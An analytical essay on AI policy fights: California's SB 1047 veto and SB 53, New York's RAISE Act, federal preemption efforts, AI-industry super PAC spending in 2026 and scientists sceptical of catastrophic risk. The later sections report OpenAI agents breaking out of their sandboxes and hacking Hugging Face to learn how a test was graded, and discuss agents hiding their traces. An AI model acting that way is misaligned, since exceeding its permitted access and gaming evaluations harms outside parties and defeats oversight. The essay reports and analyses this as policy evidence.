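The objection about size had some merit. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but it could not have lowered the $100 million minimum cost, except by adjusting it for inflation. A dangerous model that cost less would therefore have escaped the law whatever the agency did. According to Brookings, legislators had added the cost test to protect smaller companies as computing became cheaper. The test answered the complaint about start-ups but widened the gap that Newsom then cited.

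His objection about basic functions is weaker. A general-purpose model that harmlessly summarises emails for one customer can also help another plan a cyberattack. The US Chamber's argument that California would duplicate federal efforts is also weaker now. Those efforts were largely voluntary, and President Trump revoked the main executive order behind them in January 2025.

Supporters of the bill doubted that Newsom had given his real reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, argued that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that covered more models. He offered three other explanations: Newsom's concern for the industry, successful lobbying and presidential ambition. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* mentions that Andreessen Horowitz had hired a lobbyist close to Newsom and that the investor Ron Conway, a major Democratic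 donor, reportedly campaigned hard against the bill.

These connections are weak evidence, because powerful supporters were also trying to reach him. Shortly before the veto, Newsom said that SB 1047 was the sort of bill whose outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was". That suggests that persuasion mattered, but it doesn't show who persuaded him. He also had long-standing reasons to be wary of regulation. As a young businessman he resented a city rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop, and in 2013 he wrote a book about the need for government to adopt technology faster.

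He did not always side with technology companies. In the same month he signed a law restricting "addictive" social media feeds for children, over the objections of two technology trade associations. But he also vetoed, for the second year running, a bill requiring human operators in driverless trucks.

### What SB 53 revealed about the veto

A year later, in September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, issue transparency reports and report serious incidents to the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. It does not impose a general duty of reasonable care, ban the release of dangerous models or require audits.

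SB 53 also selects models by the amount of computing used to train them, a criterion Newsom had criticised when he vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier. He signed SB 53 anyway, which suggests that he cared more about the burdens in SB 1047 that SB 53 dropped. This is a fairly good but inconclusive test of the reasons in his veto message. He may have changed his mind about thresholds, since he asked a group of experts for advice after the veto and they reported in June 2025. A crude threshold also matters less when the law mainly requires companies to publish documents.

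Newsom's signing of SB 53 also shows that industry opposition wasn't enough to stop every bill. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reports that OpenAI had asked Newsom to let AI companies comply only with federal standards, and that Andreessen Horowitz had suggested that some Californian bills could be unconstitutional. Anthropic, however, endorsed SB 53. The industry had also been divided over the amended SB 1047, but SB 53's rules were mild enough for Newsom to sign.

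The proposed norm was therefore delayed by a year and then weakened. KQED noted that SB 1047 would have imposed requirements similar to those companies had accepted voluntarily at the White House in 2023, so the veto also kept much of that work voluntary. There is moderate evidence that opponents contributed to the veto. They asked Newsom to veto the bill, had access to him and gave him arguments that he partly repeated. The evidence that he would have signed it without their opposition is weak, because his own views and the bill's defects could also have led him to veto it.

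### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, with overwhelming majorities in both houses. *RTFB*, an essay by a supporter of the act, reports that Andreessen Horowitz had tried to stop the bill by circulating a memo against it and reportedly calling legislators. An industry super PAC later spent heavily against the election of the act's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores.

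Under a New York practice called chapter amendments, Governor Kathy Hochul could sign the bill after legislative leaders agreed to pass certain changes in the next session. These changes can range from technical corrections to major dilutions, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Hochul could also wait until the end of the year to act, as she did in 2023 before vetoing a ban on non-compete agreements that legislators had passed in June.

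Hochul opened the negotiations with a complete rewrite of the RAISE Act that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, City & State New York (2025) reported. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that she reportedly threatened a veto otherwise. After a stalemate, legislators accepted much of the Californian text but won back some of their own provisions. The Senate passed the resulting amendments 58 to 1, and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki.

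| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Models trained with over 10^26 operations, with the main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million | Models above 10^26 operations, from developers that had spent over $100 million on training | Largely as in SB 53, with exemptions for academic research |
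| Limit on release | None that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No limit | None that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No limit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

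The *Guide to the RAISE Act* gives the original fines, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) compares the two final laws. The chart notes that New York's law is more ambitious in another way besides its deadline and repeat penalties, because it lets regulators write detailed rules themselves. California instead relies on recommendations to the legislature to keep its definitions current.

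Opponents had asked for some of these changes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had complained after the vote that the bill threatened multimillion-dollar penalties for minor, technical violations, and the maximum fines later fell by 90 percent. Companies had long warned about a patchwork of state laws, and Hochul brought New York's bill much closer to California's text. It is less clear whether anyone asked her to remove the limit on release, which may have disappeared because the Californian text had nothing similar.

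There is strong evidence that Hochul weakened the act. Legislators had passed a stricter version, she opened negotiations with a milder text, and most of that text ended up in the law. The legislators had good reason to compromise, since a veto would have meant starting again the following year. Brazil and its allies faced a similar choice in the Geneva weapons talks.

There is moderate evidence that industry opposition caused Hochul to start from SB 53. A governor who only wanted the two states' laws to match would have done the same. But City & State New York reports that California had already changed SB 53 significantly at the request of AI developers. If so, companies influenced New York's law indirectly, even if no lobbyist had spoken to Hochul. Opponents who wanted no law at all, such as Andreessen Horowitz, still failed to prevent one.

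### The moratorium and its opponents

Opponents of AI limits need a new federal law to preempt state AI laws, so supporters of limits have the advantages of defending the status quo. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill, which the Senate could pass without any Democratic votes. Senator Ted Cruz then tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband.

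State officials from both parties objected, including 17 Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was worried about her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that exempted such laws, but withdrew her support a day later and moved to strike the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it.

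That margin exaggerates the size of the coalition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he couldn't save it. The Democrats had 47 votes and needed only four Republicans to win. The shortened version offered just before the vote is more informative than the count, because supporters who were sure of a majority would have had no reason to halve the moratorium's length. Together with Blackburn's withdrawal, it is strong evidence that Republican resistance defeated the measure.

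The winning coalition didn't agree on what AI laws should contain. Some of its members mainly wanted to protect children or musicians, and others objected to federal interference in state affairs. They only had to agree that the existing arrangement should continue, which is usually easier than agreeing on a replacement. SB 1047's opponents had the same advantage, since a start-up investor and a Democratic congresswoman could both ask for a veto without agreeing on an alternative.

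### Executive pressure, Colorado and the EU

After losing in the Senate, the White House tried to restrain state AI laws without a statute. The December 2025 executive order created the Justice Department's task force on these laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that existing federal rules override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC denies that either the president or the commission can override state AI laws.

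Colorado is the best candidate for a case in which opponents succeeded. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the state's 2024 act, and legislators replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. This timing is consistent with the lawsuits having caused the retreat, but it doesn't prove that they did (it passes a hoop test). Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the act in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it in 2025. There is moderate evidence that opposition in general contributed to the outcome, but only weak evidence that the lawsuits were decisive.

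The European Union's delay is similar. Its AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Colorado's original act had a comparable purpose. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a postponement that November, and the EU has since adopted one. The delay followed the request and resembles it, which fits the view that companies caused the delay. However, the technical standards that companies would use to comply were running late, and officials might have postponed the duties for that reason alone. A researcher could separate these explanations by checking whether the EU also postponed duties that didn't depend on the missing standards.

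### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has returned to the subject with bills that combine preemption with some federal duties. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze in a House discussion draft. According to Broadband Breakfast, they predicted that technology companies would "weaponize such a provision in court".

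Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate the companies that use AI systems. On 19 November, 16 days after the congressional elections, Trahan published the outline of her rewrite, which spares stricter state laws. The timing makes the Democrats' victory a more likely explanation for the change than a letter from June. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hasn't signed on to the new version.

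Under a federal minimum, officials or judges would have to decide which state laws are more protective. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is clearly stricter than California's 15 days, but a law that required faster reports and exempted more companies would be hard to rank overall.

The complaint about inconsistent state laws has some merit. At the December panel that Keith covered, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may keep to do so. A company may be unable to meet both requirements. Most differences between AI safety laws are easier to manage. A developer that reports incidents to New York within 72 hours can send California the same report. The complaint is also weaker for frontier AI than it was in 2024, when nobody knew how far the states would diverge, because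 New York has since adopted most of SB 53's text.

Alan Butler of EPIC answered at the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave the courts to resolve direct conflicts under existing law. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, objected to any three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

In January the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats can therefore block a bill that cancels strong state laws, and Trump can probably block one that protects them, so the state laws will stay in force unless a compromise passes or a court accepts the administration's arguments.

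## Lobbying and campaign finance records

The dispute over state AI laws carried over into the congressional elections of November 2026. Two rival networks of super PACs, both with backers in the AI industry, put well over $100 million into the campaign, based on figures in a Bloomberg analysis republished by NDTV Profit. Researchers can trace much of that money from donors to particular advertisements, but linking it to a law is far harder.

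### What disclosure records contain

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies report each quarter how much they spent and which bills or subjects they raised. They don't have to reveal whether they supported a bill or what changes they asked for. A company could endorse a safety bill in public and ask legislators in private to remove the penalties, without disclosing that request in its report. The spending total also covers every subject the company lobbies on, so a rise in Meta's spending might have nothing to do with frontier AI.

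Super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Some nonprofits that spend on politics do not have to name their donors, as Koltai (2026) explains in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. If such a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the filing names the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors. Nonprofits can also pay for issue advertising, which promotes a policy without asking people to vote for anyone. Leading the Future, the main industry network, has a nonprofit arm called Build American AI that can run such ads without disclosing its donors, HR NEWS (2026) reports. Build American AI has urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

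Personal contacts mostly don't appear in filings. OpenAI has stressed that it is independent of Leading the Future, but its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, took part in early conversations about founding the group, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo.

Interviews can reveal some of what the filings miss, because people who work in policy may know of meetings and job offers that no form records, although they may also overestimate the influence of a lobbyist they dislike. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier interview study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), in which Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two co-authors examined how AI companies might capture their regulators. The study appeared before the AI industry had large super PACs of its own, so researchers conducting new interviews should ask whether legislators now see election spending as part of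 the same industry pressure.

### Leading the Future and Meta's committees

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its main committee passes most of its money to two affiliates, Think Big (for Democrats) and American Mission (for Republicans), and had given each $20 million by early November 2026, according to Koltai. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and sources tied to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave another $100 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

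The group is modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, and shares large donors and a strategist, Josh Vlasto, with it. Fairshake built up a very large fund, spent it on friendly candidates in both parties, and attacked a few prominent critics. The Los Angeles Times reports that Fairshake spent $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, who led the Banking Committee. Brown won a Senate race in 2026, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler.

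Fairshake also avoided talking about its own industry, and Leading the Future copied that too. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many of the AI networks' advertisements never mention AI. Leading the Future's money paid for one saying that Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA", and for another calling the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". This differs from rhetorical antipreneurship, because someone who argues against a norm has to mention it. Candidates could look up who had paid for the advertisements, but voters who saw only the advertisements learned nothing about AI policy, so the election results are poor evidence of what voters thought about it.

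Meta concentrated on the states. It put $65 million into four super PACs, including $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a group in California, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes the American Technology Excellence Project as partly an attempt to counter state regulation of AI. Spending on congressional races therefore leaves out a large part of the industry's effort. The two committees returned $25 million to Meta in July and August 2026, and the company said only that it was making "adjustments".

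### Public First

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a gift that pays for the nonprofit's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

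Many of those other donors are anonymous, so the network that wants AI companies to disclose more is less open about its donors than its opponent, Leading the Future. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

The split only partly follows company lines. The two largest backers of Dream NYC, a smaller super PAC that supported a candidate known for AI safety, were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee. Both networks also have commercial interests behind them. Anthropic may gain if rules favour companies that already spend heavily on safety, and Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars invested in companies that the rules might constrain.

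### Why the spending totals differ

News organisations published several totals for the same election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) repeats figures from WIRED and the tracker Tech Influence Watch. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) repeats figures from TechCrunch.

| Amount | What it covers | Who counted |
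|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries | The Intercept (Sledge) |
| $27.4 million | Leading the Future, primaries | TechCrunch (via UA.News) |
| $7.4 million | Leading the Future, general election to 26 October | The Intercept (via HR NEWS) |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future, general election | WIRED (via Stan) |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, whole campaign | Bloomberg (via NDTV Profit) |
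| More than $63 million | Public First, whole campaign | Public First (via NDTV Profit) |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Tech Influence Watch (via Stan) |

Analysts' totals differ partly because they cover different dates and groups, and partly because they count different things as spending. The narrowest measure is money spent directly for or against a named candidate. A broader one might add staff, polling, issue advertising and state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. Transfers between committees can also be counted twice. One Public First committee passed $4 million to another, so adding up both committees' payments would include that money two times.

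Public First's own spending figure is the hardest to check. Subtracting TechCrunch's number for Leading the Future from The Intercept's total for both networks leaves about $23 million for Public First's primaries, and it had spent only $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October. The group claims more than two and a half times those two amounts combined. Late advertising, the nonprofit's own work and grants to other committees may account for the difference, but outsiders can't see all of that spending.

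### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by roughly 39 to 35 percent.

The AI networks' spending favoured Bores, but he lost to Lasher. According to HR NEWS, a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher, which makes the two sides' outside spending about equal. Lasher also had the endorsements of Governor Kathy Hochul and the retiring congressman. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned against treating the result as a simple success for AI money. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed a prominent opponent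 without gaining an obvious ally.

The attack may even have helped Bores, because it let him run as the candidate the AI industry feared. The advertisements mostly attacked him on subjects other than AI, such as his past work for the data company Palantir, which has contracts with US immigration authorities.

Two of the super PAC's donors pulled back after the victory. In September, Brockman dropped plans to give a further $25 million. He told colleagues in an internal message that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction. The New York Times obtained the message, and Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes it. Bloomberg reports that many OpenAI employees had objected after the Bores race. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself in October.

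Leading the Future then spent little on the general election. Brockman's withdrawal can't have forced it to spend less, since the network still had $34 million in cash in late October. Observers told Sledge that the industry had recognised how unpopular it was, which is probably part of the explanation. But Public First also held back, despite having a more popular message, and a few million dollars often has the most effect in primaries.

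### A late bet in South Carolina

The largest exception was the South Carolina Senate race. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Bloomberg put the amount at more than $4.1 million. Graham lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

Graham's defeat does not show that the money had no effect. Miller and colleagues report that Building the Future entered the race in its final weeks, as a seat that had looked safe came into doubt. Donors sent money because Graham was in trouble, so her weakness may explain both the spending and the defeat. Republicans also lost across the country that night, including many whom no AI group had backed.

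### What win rates show

By early counts, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, or 85 percent, with two races still undecided. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17, or 59 percent. Bloomberg's report does not divide either list into safe and contested seats, but an invented division shows how much it could matter:

| | Safe seats | Contested seats | All seats |
|---|---|---|---|
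| Leading the Future | 39 of 40 (98%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Public First | 7 of 7 (100%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

In this example, Public First does better in both kinds of seat but has a much lower overall rate because most of its candidates ran in hard races, an effect called Simpson's paradox. The true division may be less striking, but WIRED found that Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats and that most of its candidates in competitive races lost. Those who lost included Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom the group supported in his primary, won a contested seat.

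Any division of seats into safe and competitive should also give the date of the ratings used. In the spring, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* described Flint's district as reliably Republican. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) said that three primary victories, one of them in North Carolina, had "all but" guaranteed the industry three friendly lawmakers. Ratings from before the spending began would class Flint's defeat as a loss in a safe seat, whereas ratings from October might not.

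In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who wins. By the summer, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, and Public First's only loss was Bores, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. But both networks often supported front-runners. Flint won his primary by 30 points after Leading the Future's side spent $877,000 on advertising, but he also had Trump's endorsement. A better test of the super PACs' influence would compare candidates who had similar polls, endorsements and funds before the super PACs chose between them.

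Even a candidate who won because of donors' money may not vote as the donors hope. McAdams, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after his victory, and Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules. The spending may still have made politicians more willing to listen to the donors. Public First could expect the same from Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, after spending over $1.6 million to help her.

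### Deterrence

Spending can also influence legislators it doesn't target. Suppose 40 state legislators are considering an AI safety bill, and the campaign against Bores leads ten of them to drop the idea. FEC records would show the spending against Bores but not its effect on those ten.

Early in 2026 Doug Calidas, of the pro-regulation group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said members of both parties were "scared" that the AI industry would repeat what Fairshake had done. After the Bores race, Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* quoted Nathan Calvin as saying that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of Leading the Future. Both men want stricter rules, so Calvin had a reason to play down the threat. His view gained some support when Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the best-known state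 AI laws, won seats in Congress. But both had committed to regulating AI years earlier, and deterrence should work mainly on people who are still undecided.

Researchers could look for deterrence indirectly by comparing state legislators who plan to run for Congress with colleagues who are about to retire, since the first group has more to fear from a federal super PAC. If the first group sponsored fewer AI safety bills after August 2025 and the second did not, that would be fairly good evidence of deterrence, especially if the gap narrowed after the industry's setbacks.

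Opponents of AI regulation may need to frighten relatively few people. After the election, Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded supporters of regulation that they need 60 votes in the Senate. Forty-one reluctant senators could block them.

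## Scientists who dispute catastrophic risk

Several prominent scientists have given politicians an argument for opposing AI safety bills. These scientists think that warnings of extinction or catastrophe are mistaken, premature or badly framed, though they disagree about why and about what governments should do.

### LeCun on language models and safe design

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio now warn about AI, but LeCun has "zero concerns" about recent incidents with rogue agents, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs.

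LeCun's main argument is that large language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next word in a text, won't lead to human-level intelligence. He made this argument to students in Paris in September 2026 (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). In an April lecture summarised by Brown University (2026), he said that an intelligent system needs a "world model", which lets the system plan by predicting the results of each action it might take.

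Some of LeCun's criticisms of language models are outdated. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his complaint that they use the same amount of computation on every response and can't think for long about a hard problem. Reasoning models now work through many intermediate steps and use more computation on harder questions. In Seoul in October, LeCun said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The exception is large because hacking and AI research both consist largely of software work.

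Even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence, he could be wrong about danger. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to find out how a test was graded, ran on the kind of model he considers a dead end. He blames the sandboxes (the isolated environments that should have contained the agents), which he calls "leaky and horribly designed", and says such incidents are "totally preventable". He may well be right, but if a leading company failed to take basic precautions, that failure is a reason to require them.

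He also argues that engineers can make AI safe by design. His proposed "objective-driven" systems would look for actions that achieve an objective without breaking built-in guardrails. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts this with language models, which companies make safer by fine-tuning (further training that makes some answers less likely). But somebody has to write the guardrails, and a machine can follow a rule like "Don't injure anyone" only if it recognises injury in unfamiliar situations and correctly predicts the effects of its actions. Nobody has yet built a system of this kind with the abilities of today's best language models, so there is little to test.

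LeCun compares the problem to aircraft, which people made safe through careful engineering and regulation. The comparison also supports his opponents, because regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers. Digital Watch reports that he thinks human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, which leaves little time to build similar oversight. He has also called language models "intrinsically unsafe", according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. If he is right, that is an argument for restricting the products that most AI companies now sell.

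### Ng and Mitchell

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. More recently, he has argued that governments should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology, because an electric motor can drive a blender or a guided bomb and only the use makes it dangerous.

Unlike a motor, which does nothing until someone puts it into a machine, an AI agent can do damage before it becomes a product. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, when there was no customer or application. A law covering only applications would have placed no duty on OpenAI until its agents had broken into someone else's computers.

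Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit while common sense lags behind. She thinks it is barely coherent to imagine a machine that could outwit humanity but couldn't see that people don't want to die for its goal. She also warns that words such as "understand" lead people to credit machines with human abilities they lack.

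But a system that understands what people want may not act on it, just as a con artist understands his victims and still cheats them. It could predict that its developers would object to something and do it anyway, if training had rewarded results more than obedience.

Mitchell's warning about language was useful in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described OpenAI's agents as a series of "secret AI civilizations". The neuroscientist Anil Seth replied that such language was dangerously misleading, although he agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things". Marcus (2026) endorsed Seth's criticism in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. A plainer description is that software pursued a test result by means nobody had authorised. Hugging Face would have needed the same defences under either description.

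### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out the most detailed alternative to the catastrophic view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

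Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods from their applications and adoption. A laboratory can improve a method quickly, but companies then have to build products, and users have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect economic change to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

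The journalist Derek Thompson accepts this account of the labour market but not of the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor replied to him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), conceding that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion therefore offers little reassurance about misuse. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and they point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have long been freely available to both sides and have mainly strengthened defence.

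Biosecurity is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* treats it as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at those points, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Their alternative to restricting AI depends on such resilience, by which they mean the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, but they admit that governments have invested too little in it.

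Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster against its developer's wishes, a "speculative" risk. They mean that research could show the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in early 2025, before more measurements settled the question. They also expect companies to catch dangerous systems early. For example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

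The attack on Hugging Face partly fits that prediction. The agents pursued a narrow goal too far during a test. But the test harmed an outside company, and slow adoption couldn't have prevented the harm, because a developer can run a new model as soon as it exists. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in their newsletter in September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor say they paid too little attention to risks during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

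Some scientists who dispute catastrophic risk argue that rogue behaviour became visible while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is true of the known incidents, but an agent that hid its traces well would not be among them, so these incidents can't show that all agents are bad at hiding them.

They reject "nonproliferation" policies, such as licences to build powerful models and bans on open weights. They think these would concentrate power and fail badly once a dangerous capability leaked. They also hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Supporters of limits can appeal to the same principle, since people who would bear the risk might reasonably refuse to have it imposed on them.

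Narayanan and Kapoor's essay implies that laws meant to contain a superintelligence would be premature. But they also recommend transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which they think would help whatever AI turns out to be. California's SB 53 contains versions of all three. A writer in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, takes the essay to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature, but anyone who cites it against every safety law leaves out much of what Narayanan and Kapoor propose. They are competitor entrepreneurs in Bloomfield's sense, because they promote resilience as a different standard.

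### How these scientists entered policy

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models are less capable than their makers claim. He also told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government needed a new agency to oversee AI. These views are compatible because an unreliable system can do harm through its mistakes. Marcus (2026) again dismissed extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but said that AI was already causing harm and carried many real risks.

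In June 2023, LeCun and Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two thirds of the audience thought it did before the debate, and slightly fewer thought so afterwards. LeCun testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee that September, and Ng took part in a closed Senate forum on catastrophic risk in December.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that sceptics of catastrophic risk came together largely over SB 1047 in 2024. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars who thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority based on premises they didn't share. LeCun and Ng opposed the bill, while Hinton and Bengio supported it. Marcus also supported it, which shows that people who doubt AI will cause extinction can still favour limits.

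Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who created the ImageNet image collection, was probably the most influential scientific opponent of California's SB 1047. She has mostly stressed harms nearer than extinction. In August 2024 she wrote that the bill would hurt academic researchers, small companies and open models, and Nancy Pelosi cited her in opposing it. After vetoing the bill, Governor Newsom asked Li to help lead the expert group that reported in June 2025. The group recommended transparency, outside assessment of models and incident reporting, and wrote in a draft of its report that policy should also address risks nobody had yet observed. SB 53 drew on this work.

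Li was therefore a creative resister. Her article gave the bill's opponents a respectable argument, and her appointment shows that Newsom valued her advice, but neither proves that she caused the veto. Her later work helped produce a law, though it was milder than the bill she had opposed.

Influence on other officials is harder to trace. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan advised policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion". Forlini notes that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, shares LeCun's view that OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Bessent said so in September, before LeCun's interview appeared, so he can't have got the idea from it.

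### What surveys of AI researchers measure

Famous dissenters may represent most of their colleagues or very few. AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest survey on the subject several times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in journals. About 15 percent of those contacted replied. They answered in October 2023, long before the AI agents of 2026.

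One version of the question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

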